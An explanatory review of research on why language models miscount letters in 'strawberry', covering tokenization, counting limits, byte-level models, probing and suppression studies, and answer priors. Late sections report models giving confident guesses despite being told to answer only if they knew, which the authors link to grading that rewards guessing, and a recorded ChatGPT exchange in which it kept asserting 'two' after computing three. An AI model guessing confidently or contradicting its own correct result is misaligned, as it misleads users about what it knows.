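*SyntaxBench* also shows that the 2024 scores are dated. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 95.8% of the strings, and even the 2-billion-parameter version scored 69.8%. An earlier Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 42.4% on Xu and Ma's word-length question, though without examples and on different words.

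### How far a model can count in one pass

To answer directly, a model must count within its layers, and theorists have looked for limits on how far it can count this way. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) analyses transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. According to Xu and Ma's summary, the size of a transformer's embeddings limits its ability to count, and counting becomes harder as the number of different characters grows.

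Intuitively, a model has to keep its tallies in a list of numbers. Each symbol can have its own place if the list is at least as long as the number of different symbols; otherwise, the tallies overlap. English has 26 letters, and a model such as Qwen3.8-27B works with lists of 5,120 numbers, so this limit should not matter for a single word. Fu and colleagues also point out that many current models are larger than the sizes at which the limit applies.

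Xu and Ma looked for the predicted pattern in GPT-4o and Llama 3. They first varied the number of different letters in words of a fixed length, then varied the length while keeping the number of different letters fixed. Accuracy fell as words got longer, starting at about ten letters, the length of "strawberry", but it did not fall as the number of different letters increased.

Zhang and colleagues describe another limit, which concerns the number of steps. People count larger quantities one item at a time. If sᵢ is the running count after letter i, then

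sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + 1 if letter i is the target, and sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each value of a running count depends on the one before it, so counting through a string of n letters takes n sequential steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it runs out of steps when the string is long enough. Writing out the running count in a chain of thought removes this limit.

However, a model doesn't have to count one item at a time, because attention can combine information from many positions at once. Suppose each letter of "strawberry" has its own token, with a 1 for every r and a 0 for every other letter. Equal attention to all ten positions gives an average of 0.3, and multiplying by the length gives 3, without a running count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone can set a transformer's weights by hand so that it counts this way, but they argue that ordinary training doesn't lead to such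 solutions in a form that works for any length. They also expect a model of GPT-4's size to have enough layers to count up to ten, and "strawberry" has only three r's.

Language models can usually count well past three when they receive the items separately. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on rows of identical items, such as a's separated by commas, adding one item at a time. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. This task is easier than counting the r's in a word, because the model doesn't have to pick out which items to count.

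The format of the items also affects how far a model can count. One leading model counted a's up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tried 11 such formats on 16 models and found that differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the limit (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the format accounted for 6%. Among six open models whose limits were closer together, model differences accounted for 39% and format for 30%. A counter that worked on abstract items would have the same limit whatever the separator.

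### Models that read bytes

The most direct test of tokenization's effect is to train a model without it. A byte-level model reads single bytes, and each unaccented English letter is one byte. It receives "strawberry" as ten separate inputs, both in training and when it answers. If models failed only because tokenization hides the letters, a byte-level model should do very well on questions about letters.

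*From Bytes to Ideas* compares a byte-level design called AU-Net with a byte-pair model of 7.5 billion parameters. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) uses CUTE, a set of tasks on the manipulation of words and characters, and reports the following percentages for the character tasks:

| Task | Byte-pair model | Byte-level AU-Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spell out a word | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| Assemble a word from its letters | 80.6 | 91.7 |
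| Decide whether a letter is in a word (guessing gives 50%) | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Delete a letter | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Insert a letter | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Substitute a letter | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Swap letters | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The byte-level model did better on five of the seven tasks, most clearly on spelling. But it failed at more than three quarters of the deletions, and it was worse than the byte-pair model at deciding whether a letter occurs in a word. Access to all the letters didn't teach it how to use them. None of the seven tasks asks for a count, so they bear only indirectly on the strawberry question.

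*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes a smaller comparison that controlled training more tightly. Its two models each had 350 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One used byte-pair tokens from a vocabulary of about 8,000, and the other read bytes in fixed-size groups. After equal fine-tuning, the byte model scored higher on a character-manipulation benchmark. The byte-pair model scored higher on a test of factual recall and two multiple-choice sets, and the two tied on the remaining tasks. Since the models shared their data and training recipe, it is reasonable to attribute the difference in character manipulation to the form of the input.

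Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a much larger existing model, Qwen3.8-27B, to work on bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, leaving the 256 possible bytes and some special symbols. They kept all the other weights and continued training on bytes. Without written reasoning, the model's score rose from 75.2 to 84.0 on CUTE, from 81.6 to 93.9 on a Chinese version of such tasks, and from 54.4 to 64.0 on their own questions about Chinese characters.

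Some of these gains may come from the new training material rather than from reading bytes. About 40% of it (by the bytes the model learned to predict) came from dictionaries of characters and words, and the original model didn't receive this extra practice. The conversion also had drawbacks. A Chinese character takes three bytes, and the converted model lost some of its knowledge about characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes. It also produced Chinese text at only about a quarter of the original speed.

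### Reconciling the results

The papers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest, because they use "tokenization" in different senses. One claim is that splitting a word into tokens hides its letters when the model answers. Xu and Ma's experiment with forced single-letter tokens shows that this isn't a complete explanation. Another claim is that a model trained on multi-letter tokens gets too little practice with letters to become good at counting them. Xu and Ma's experiment can't refute this, because all their models were trained on multi-letter tokens. The second claim has some support from the comparison of matched models with 350 million parameters, and from Cosma and colleagues' finding that a small model learned letter skills much sooner with direct access to the letters.

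Xu and Ma found that separators gave no consistent benefit, while Zhang and colleagues found large gains, some of them even in direct answers. The difference in test material probably explains much of this. Xu and Ma used real words, whose spelling a model has partly learned, and the right answer was usually "one", so separators added little information. Zhang and colleagues used random strings, which have no learned spelling, and the correct totals were usually well above one. For such strings, the model depends on the tokens it receives to identify the letters. It also has much more to add up, which is why it needed the running count as well.

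Fu and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation if tokenization and counting can both cause errors. Repeated letters make both steps harder, since the model needs more exact information about its tokens and has a larger total to compute. A correlation between repeated letters and errors therefore can't show which step is responsible. The length-matched comparisons in *SyntaxBench* are also compatible with this explanation, because an effect of token size doesn't rule out an effect of counting. The evidence is strong against both the view that hidden letters are the only cause and the view that tokenization plays no part.

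How much tokenization and counting each contribute to the answer "two" for "strawberry" is a separate question. Models can easily count to three when they receive the items separately, and theory doesn't rule this out either. If GPT-4o is missing information about the word, the gap is still most likely the double r, but this is uncertain because error rates are similar for double letters within a token and across tokens. The answers alone don't show whether a model has no record of three r's or has computed three and then written "two".

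## The correct count inside the model and the wrong count in its answer

A model that wrongly answers "two" may still have the correct count, three, recorded in its hidden states. Researchers can look for it in open models, whose parameters are public. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* and concluded that models often compute the correct count and then suppress it in their last layers. If so, a model can identify the letters and count them correctly but still give the wrong answer. Their experiments show that hidden states contain information about letter counts, but are less convincing evidence that the models had computed a count or that anything suppressed it.

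### Answers close to chance

Datta and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They generated 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as the correct answer. They took the most probable token as the model's reply, so these were direct answers. Balancing the counts removes the advantage of always answering "one", which would have scored well on Xu and Ma's test. Guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that.

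The Qwen and Gemma models failed by answering "1" for most words, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts, with little relation to the word. Datta and colleagues also found that Qwen and Gemma did especially badly on vowels and on letters that appear at both ends of a word. Answering "1" so often could by itself produce this pattern, since a letter at both ends occurs at least twice and vowels often repeat.

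The unfinished sentence may have made the task harder. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found in *Character Information in Language Models* that larger models tend to continue such a sentence instead of answering, unless the prompt includes worked examples. But when Datta and colleagues asked ordinary questions of instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, the models still reached only about 40%.

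### Reading counts with probes

To find out whether the models had information about the counts, Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer. They took the training words from Wiktionary, using 1,000 words without the letter and 1,000 for each count that had enough words. No test word appeared in the training set.

They placed the probes at three positions in the text. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over all letters:

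| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single token | Occurrences in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Occurrences in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Occurrences in the whole word | Below 80% in every layer |

The last position matters most because the answer comes from there. The probes for the other models also scored above 80% at the end of the word in most layers. Datta and colleagues report that probes could read the correct count whether the model's answer was right or wrong. A probe could therefore get far more counts right than the model did.

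The averages include some easy cases. Few words contain two q's, for example, so the probe for q probably had to detect only whether the letter was present. Most tokens also contain a given letter once or not at all, which may have helped the probes on single tokens.

### The logit lens and activation patching

Datta and colleagues then looked for the point at which the correct answer loses. The logit lens is a way of following an answer through the layers. It takes the conversion into token probabilities that normally follows the last layer and applies it to an earlier hidden state, as if the model had stopped there. At each stage, Datta and colleagues computed

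gap = P(answer the model finally gives) − P(correct answer)

They averaged this over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and the gap widened towards the end. The last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. They also estimated how much probability individual components took from the correct answer:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
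| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network, second-to-last layer | 4% | Negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward network, last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Qwen's two last-layer figures add up to 17% rather than 30%, possibly because one measure tracks how much the habitual answer gains and the other how much the correct one loses. The figures also varied a lot between prompts. Datta and colleagues call these components a "negative circuit", which overrides the correct count in favour of a simple habit.

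The logit lens only observes the model. Activation patching changes a hidden state to see whether the answer changes. In one of their examples, the first prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple" (one) and the second for the number of a's in "ada" (two). The researchers record the hidden states on the first prompt, run the model on the second, and replace one hidden state with the recorded one. If the answer moves towards "1", that state carries information that affects the answer. The score is

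restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second)

where Δ is the model's preference for "1" over the other two counts. A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the preference from the first prompt, and 0 means that it had no effect. A negative score means that it moved the preference the wrong way.

Patching showed information moving from the word and the letter to later tokens in the middle and late layers, but no single attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention) consistently carried it. Small effects, mostly below 5%, appeared across many layers. One head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative score of 10% to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as further evidence of suppression in the last layer. However, they label the head as part of layer 32, which is not the last of the model's 36 layers.

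Larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same habits and a similar pattern in the late layers. Most instruction-tuned models switched to a mixture of "1" and "2", but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still mostly answered "1" and scored slightly higher than the others. Datta and colleagues attribute its higher score to "1" being the most common count in ordinary words, but that can't help on a test with balanced counts. They conclude that neither scale nor instruction tuning solves the problem. However, they tested a narrow range of sizes, and GPT-4o did much better than small open models in both of the 2024 word tests.

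### What a probe can add by itself

A probe can predict the right count even if the model hasn't computed it. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "strawberry" contains three separate numbers, one for each r, and each is 1. A probe that gives all three a weight of 1 gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model would then have registered each r, but the probe would have added them up. Linear probes are limited to simple functions, and a sum is one of these.

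Probes can also use shortcuts. A common check is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those too. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. They argue that a simple probe can't succeed by memorizing words when every test word is new. This is a good reply to the worry about memorization, but the probe could still infer the count from word length, a shortcut that Sato and Sasano corrected for. If researchers select words by letter count, as Datta and colleagues did, the words with higher counts tend to be longer.

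Acharya and colleagues measured how much this matters in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each probe's score with a floor, the best score they could get from simple properties of the word, such as its length or which letters it contains. Their first set of words had the same problem, since length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common count. The probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models.

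Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the test to make each count equally common at every word length. They used only words with the same number of repeated letters and chose letters that revealed less about the count. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes beat the new floor of 40.4% in 14 models, by up to 25.9 percentage points. The hidden states therefore contain information about counts that these shortcuts don't explain. But even the best probe was right only about 66% of the time, on words of at most nine letters.

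The probes also outperformed the models by less than in Datta and colleagues' results. On the rebuilt count tasks, the probes did about 10 to 15 percentage points better at every model size. Acharya and colleagues caution that even this gap does not measure unused ability, because a probe learns from hundreds of labelled words while the model is given three examples.

They also replaced the question with a neutral statement that mentioned the same word and letter. About half of the signal above the floor remained. That half can't come from the model counting in response to a question. It may just be information about the word's spelling, which the probe turns into a count.

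### Suppression, loss and misalignment

The logit lens results have a simpler explanation than suppression. If the probability of "1" rises from 40% to 60% while that of the correct answer stays at 20%, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points without any suppression of the correct answer. Datta and colleagues also included only prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive at the final layer.

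When Qwen is wrong, it has usually answered "1" for a word in which the letter occurs two or three times. The same late layers presumably also make "1" more likely when the letter occurs once, where this would seem to help the model answer correctly. A fixed preference for "1" would explain both cases, even if the components involved did not respond to the correct count. The same increase would appear in a model with no information about letters.

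The lens is also hard to interpret before a model has begun to form a number. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, applied it to five small Llama and Qwen models and found that numbers became the top prediction only after 75% to 88% of the layers. Before that, neither "1" nor the correct count is likely to have much probability, so the gap between them must be small. Part of the gap's later growth may reflect the model starting to produce a number.

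Patching doesn't settle the question, because Datta and colleagues used only pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer on the first prompt. Their results show how information reaches the answer when the model does well, but not what goes wrong when it fails.

Another possible explanation is that some information about the count is lost between the word and the end of the prompt. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word, which Datta and colleagues describe as a moderate loss of information. Attention has to carry the information between those positions, and the last layers can't suppress information that never reaches them. Loss probably isn't the whole explanation, since the probes at the end of the prompt still did much better than the models. But the probes may have done better by using shortcuts or doing the adding themselves.

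In a third explanation, the count reaches the right position in a form that the output step can't read. This is the view of Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. The output step has a list of weights u for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies these weights by the numbers in the hidden state h and adds up the products to get the token's score. Suppose that h consists of a part h₀ that has nothing to do with the count, plus the count n times a fixed direction d. The score of a digit k is then

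score(k) = u_k · h₀ + n × (u_k · d)

If u_k · d is close to zero for every digit, the scores are nearly the same whether the count n is one or three. In models from three families, Garcia compared the directions that probes use to read counts with the weights of the number tokens. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, never exceeded 0.032. For random directions, it averaged 0.013.

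Garcia then retrained only the 36,864 output weights for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 49.3% to 98.0% when its output was restricted to these nine digits, but the retrained model scored 57.7% when it could output any token. On another task, counting animals in a passage, it never gave the right number when generating text freely.

The increase to 98.0% confirms that a linear readout can recover letter counts from the hidden state, but it doesn't show why the original model failed. Garcia trained the new weights on hidden states labeled with the correct counts, as one would train a probe, so the new weights could be doing the last step of the counting themselves.

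However, his logit lens results are evidence against strong suppression, at least in Qwen3-8B. On the animal task, the lens favoured the correct number for 41.6% of prompts at its best layer and 38.6% at the last layer. If late layers had been overriding many correct answers, the drop would have been much bigger.

### What an intervention would have to show

Removing a late component could support the claim of suppression if the correct answer then appeared, but a change in the answer is not enough. For example, a model with no information about letters might always answer "1". If researchers removed the component that favours "1" and the model then always answered "2", it would get every word with two occurrences right but every word with one occurrence wrong. Its accuracy would still be 33% on a test with equal numbers of words with one, two and three occurrences. A successful intervention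 would have to produce "1", "2" and "3" for the right words and leave most previously correct answers unchanged.

A repair should also work without supplying the answer. Garcia's second repair added 7.67 million trainable parameters to the attention layers, and the model then answered correctly 83.1% of the time in free generation on a mix of animal-counting, letter-counting and addition problems. This is a practical improvement, but the model was trained on correct answers, so the training may have taught it to count better instead of helping it output a count it already had.

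Datta and colleagues replaced the hidden states for "ada" with those for "apple", which changed everything the model had recorded about the word, including its meaning. To test whether a model uses a stored count, researchers would have to make a more precise change. They would have to change the state from "three r's" to "two r's", keep everything else recorded about "strawberry" the same, and see whether the answer changes to two.

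### Counting items in a list

Researchers have run more direct interventions on models that count words in a list, but this task differs from counting letters. Each common word in a list is usually a separate token, so the model receives the items it has to count, whereas it doesn't receive each letter in "strawberry" separately. The totals also differ, since lists often have ten or more items. Finding the right count for a list inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model has the right count for the letters in a word.

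Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list that repeated "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8", and Llama 3.2 3B answered "14". Yet in Llama 3.2 1B, probes predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards.

These probes are based on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions. Each additional "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the count from the prompt's length. Some evidence suggests that models confuse the two. When Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with "banana", Qwen2.5-3B still answered "10", which is the length of the list.

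Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace each wrong answer to feed-forward networks late in the model, and concluded that they overwrite a correctly encoded count. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number changed from "12" to "8" in the feed-forward network of layer 14. But "12" was also wrong, and it was the leading number before this step for every list Venkatesh tested with 8 to 15 items. A probe could read the correct count, but that count wasn't the leading number. Llama 3.2 3B was the only model in which the step replaced a correct number, changing "10" to "14", and its leading number before the step was also "10" for lists of 11 and 12 items.

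Venkatesh then removed the output of this network in the smaller model. In the larger one, he replaced it with the network's average output for lists of different words. The answers were as follows:

| Number of apples | Llama 1B, unchanged | Llama 1B, output removed | Llama 3B, output replaced by average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
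| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the smaller model, the intervention corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. In the larger model, the answers came close to the correct count, and three of the six were exactly right. This is better evidence for late interference than any of the letter-counting results, but it comes from one model and a few prompts.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models failed in different ways. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly, but only 1 in 20 lists of 11, for which it tended to answer "12". Gemma 2 27B also did worse on odd lengths. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with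 one of a few numbers in the middle of the range.

When a model answered incorrectly, a probe on its last layer still recovered the correct list length 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when the labels were shuffled. That difference rules out chance, but the probe may have used text length as a clue, since each item in the lists of common words was typically one token. A probe trained on lists of up to 10 items also failed completely on longer ones, predicting about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items.

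Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a second probe to read the wrong number that the model was about to give, and it succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time. Yet the model produces its answer from this same hidden state (and, for the second digit of a number such as 12, from the next one). A linear probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information that the probe is trained to read.

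The researchers also tried to reverse the error. In one late layer, they multiplied the output of the feed-forward network by −0.5. This corrected about 20% of the errors on lists of odd length in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma, which makes the same kind of error. Over a wider set of lists, it corrected 84 of the larger Qwen model's wrong answers but made 182 of its correct answers wrong. The researchers also tried shifting the hidden state from its typical value for the wrong number towards its typical value for the right one. This corrected 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but the researchers had to supply the right number. In Gemma, it also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of questions the model had previously answered correctly.

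Ait Hou and colleagues still interpret the errors as a failure in producing the answer, but they do not claim that the output step uses the count that the probe finds. Their results make it unlikely that a single late mechanism explains miscounting even on this simpler task. There is even less reason to assume that the mechanism in Qwen2.5-3B explains GPT-4o's answer about "strawberry".

### Present, used and stood by

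A model can have information about a count without using it, and it can use the information without settling on an answer. Different tests are needed to show that a model has the information, that it uses it, and that it has settled on an answer.

Information is present in a model if someone can recover it from the hidden states, for example with a probe. Probes give fairly good evidence that information about letter counts is present, although they may be detecting separate letters whose total the model hasn't computed. The presence of this information is, by itself, at most weak evidence that the model believes there are three r's, or that it has an ability to count them that something blocks.

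A model uses a piece of information if changing that information changes its answer in the expected way. Dai and Fan tested this on rows of identical items in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe could read the running count at every depth they examined, but shifting the count changed the answer as expected only at middle depths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar difference between what a probe reads and how a model stores a number. In a model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains, a linear probe recovered the number almost perfectly after the first layer. However, the model represented the number in several dimensions rather than along a single line, and the researchers intervened on this larger structure. The letter-counting studies contain no comparably precise test of whether a model uses its information about a total.

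A model stands by an answer if it keeps giving that answer when the circumstances change. Repeating it for an identical prompt isn't enough, because a model that always picks the most probable token has to repeat itself. Venkatesh asked Llama 3.2 3B to count the same ten apples using five differently worded instructions, and it answered "14" once, "8" twice and "10" twice. Qwen's "1" is more stable, but it stays the same even when the word changes, so we learn little from it about any particular word. To stand by "two" for "strawberry", a model would have to give that number across different wordings, give other numbers for other words, and keep its answer when a user objects.

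## Where the wrong number comes from and why models defend it

A model may lack information about the third r, fail to use it, or override it in its last layers. None of these failures explains why models usually answer "two" for "strawberry" rather than "one" or "four", which would be just as wrong. They also don't explain why ChatGPT repeated "two" when a user asked whether it was sure.

### Three explanations of "two"

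One explanation is that the model counts the tokens that contain an r. In "strawberry", the tokens "raw" and "berry" both do, so the model answers two. If models worked this way, they could undercount, because a token may contain the letter more than once, but they would never overcount. They would always correctly count a letter that occurs once.

Both predictions fail. When a letter occurred once in a word, most of the errors that Fu and colleagues recorded were counts above one, except for Mixtral-8x7B, which more often answered zero. When a letter occurred twice, models made about as many errors if both occurrences were in one token as if they were in two. A model that counts tokens would always be wrong in the first case and right in the second. GPT-4o normally receives "strawberry" as a single token, so the explanation also predicts that it would answer "one".

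Language Log published another example of overcounting in December 2024. GPT-4o counted the e's in each word of the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence and got 10 of the 71 words wrong. Eight of those ten counts were too high, such as three e's in "becomes" and two in "causes".

A narrower version of the idea is that models register a double letter as a single one. A model that did this would count two r's in "strawberry", however the tokenizer splits the word, and would count the a's in "banana" correctly. This remains a conjecture, because Fu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate repeated letters that are next to each other from those that are further apart.

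Another explanation is an answer prior, a tendency to give certain numbers whatever the word is. If this is right, models should give the same few answers for very different words, and be correct mainly when the true count is one of those answers. Researchers have tested this prediction more thoroughly than the others, and it holds for small open models. Datta and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", and that most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2". They suggest that the preference for "1" comes from ordinary text, in which most letters occur only once in a word.

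ChatGPT also runs on instruction-tuned models, so "two" could be a habit of this kind. It is less clear why the habit would favour "two" over "one". The plural in "how many r's" may make "one" a less natural reply, but this is speculation. Such a habit also can't fully explain the answers of a model as good as GPT-4o, which listed every letter count correctly for 83% of the words in Fu and colleagues' test. Many English words repeat a letter, so a fixed answer would have done much worse. At most, the habit determines the answer when the model has weak information about a word.

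Fu and colleagues found that most models overcounted letters that occur once and undercounted letters that occur two or three times. This pattern seems to reflect a prior, but part of it is unavoidable, because a model that has registered that a letter is present can only miscount a single occurrence by answering too high. The undercounting of letters that occur three times is better evidence of a prior, though missing double letters would also cause it.

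Priors may also depend on the input. Venkatesh writes that the correct answer in his list-counting experiments "cannot overcome the prior", but two of his models habitually answered "8", which is not especially small. The errors appeared when the list repeated one word but not when its words differed, so the habit can't be a fixed preference for a number.

### Echoes of spelling advice

PeterB, a commenter on Language Log, proposed that the model is answering a different question. People who ask how many r's are in "strawberry" usually want to know whether to write "-bery" or "-berry", since nobody leaves the r out of "straw", so the helpful reply is "two". If the training text contains such exchanges, "two" is the natural continuation. Another commenter said he hadn't consciously noticed the r in "straw" even after reading about it.

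This explanation predicts errors in words that contain a double letter people often misspell and the same letter elsewhere. "Occurrence", for example, has three c's, but the usual spelling advice is that it has two c's and two r's. A model that repeats this advice would answer "two" when asked to count the c's. It should have no such tendency with random strings, because nobody gives advice on spelling them.

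Another commenter replied with counts he had just obtained from ChatGPT. It gave two r's for "cranberry", as the explanation predicts, but the correct three for "elderberry". PeterB answered that some speakers drop the r in "elder", so advice about that word might cover all three r's. With this addition the explanation fits both words but is harder to refute. The commenter also noted that ChatGPT's answers changed from minute to minute. A proper test would require searching training text for such advice and then comparing many words, so for now the explanation is a conjecture.

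There is some evidence that statements in training text can have this effect. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the Qwen model's immediate guesses were close to its reasoned answers, then trained it on 50 rewordings of a false count for each question. Its accuracy on those questions was 83.4%, compared with 89.5% after training on unrelated false statements. For another 500 questions, training on true statements about them raised accuracy to 76.6%, compared with 67.0% after training on unrelated true statements. The model reasoned before answering in all four tests, so the stated counts influenced even its reasoned answers. This doesn't show that the web contains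 enough advice about "strawberry" to have the same effect.

### The DEEPSEEK trial

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reported a letter-counting error in the opposite direction. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with just the number, and only if it knew the answer. The right answer is one, but the model answered "2" or "3" in all ten independent trials. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as "6" and "7".

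None of the three explanations accounts for this. The table compares their predictions with answers from several models. The nonsense string is another of the Language Log commenter's examples. The first row uses Dang and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess for "strawberry" is also two.

| Letters to count | Correct | Number of tokens with the letter | Prior for 1 or 2 | Spelling advice | Answer given |
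| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r in "strawberry", as str / aw / berry | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 (DeepSeek-R1, first guess) |
| r in "strawberry", as one token | 3 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 (ChatGPT) |
| r in "berry", if it is one token | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 (ChatGPT) |
| D in "DEEPSEEK", as D / EEP / SEE / K | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | No prediction | 2 or 3 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| r in "frsjfrljdflsijfrlfrrr" | 6 | At most 6 | 1 or 2 | No prediction | 7 (ChatGPT) |

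The D in "DEEPSEEK" has its own token, so a model that counted tokens would get the number of D's right, and so would one that always answered "1". The word contains four E's, and the model may be mixing up the counts of different letters, but nobody has tested that. Each explanation could also be right for some words and models. "Strawberry" is a poor test case because all three explanations predict "two" for it, at least when the tokenizer splits it into fragments.

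### A poor model or an unknowable fact

Kalai and colleagues call any plausible false statement by a model a "hallucination", and they distinguish several causes. One is that the training data contains no pattern from which the model could work out the answer. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess or admit that it doesn't know.

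They put letter counting in another category, errors of a "poor model". The answer follows from a rule, but either this type of model can't represent the rule well, or it could and this particular model has learned it badly. Their theorem for questions with exactly one right answer is

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where err is the model's error rate, C is the number of possible answers, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of that type could achieve when judging whether an answer is valid. In their example, a very simple model predicts each word from only the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't tell the sentences apart. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, its error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

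For letter counting, Kalai and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 instead of giving a value for opt. R1 reliably counts letters by spelling out the word and checking each letter in turn. If both models learned from similar data, the information must have been available to both, and R1 is the better model for the task. Kalai and colleagues add that reasoning helps R1 overcome the difficulty of receiving its input as tokens. They also mention that questions about letters may be unlike most training text, but consider this a smaller factor because reasoning models can answer such questions.

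The comparison is good evidence that letter counts aren't like birthdays. But it changes both the model and the form of the answer, because the prompt told V3 to give only a number while R1 wrote out its steps. Dang and colleagues tested R1 both ways on letter-counting questions in Chinese. It was right 99.2% of the time with reasoning and 55.8% when they made it answer immediately (taking the most common of 64 answers). Much of R1's advantage therefore seems to come from writing out the steps, and "poor model" may be too broad a label for an error that depends so much on how the same model answers.

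### Why models give a confident number

The prompt about "DEEPSEEK" asked for a number only if the model knew it, but the models gave one anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward confident guesses.

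They propose that tests instead state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about "strawberry". With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point and answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so answering loses 2 points on average, and the model should reply that it doesn't know.

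This explains why a model would give a number at all, but not why it would give "two" rather than any other number. It is also an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether different grading would change answers about letters. Even under the new rules, a model would have to estimate p reasonably well, and a model that assigned "two" a high probability would still give that answer.

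### Two recorded exchanges

The best-known examples of models defending a wrong count come from single conversations that people shared because the replies were striking, so they can't show how often models behave this way.

In the August 2024 exchange reproduced in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, ChatGPT repeatedly answered "two", so the user asked it to count the r's in "straw" and "berry" separately. It gave one for "straw" and two for "berry", with a total of three, but its answer for "strawberry" was still two. The blogger reported reproducing only the first answer of "two".

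If the exchange is genuine, ChatGPT could count the r's in both parts and add 1 + 2. It could still get the whole word wrong because "strawberry" normally has its own token, and information about the letters of one token doesn't automatically carry over to another. But missing information about the word can't explain why ChatGPT wrote the right total by the end of the conversation and then contradicted it in the next sentence.

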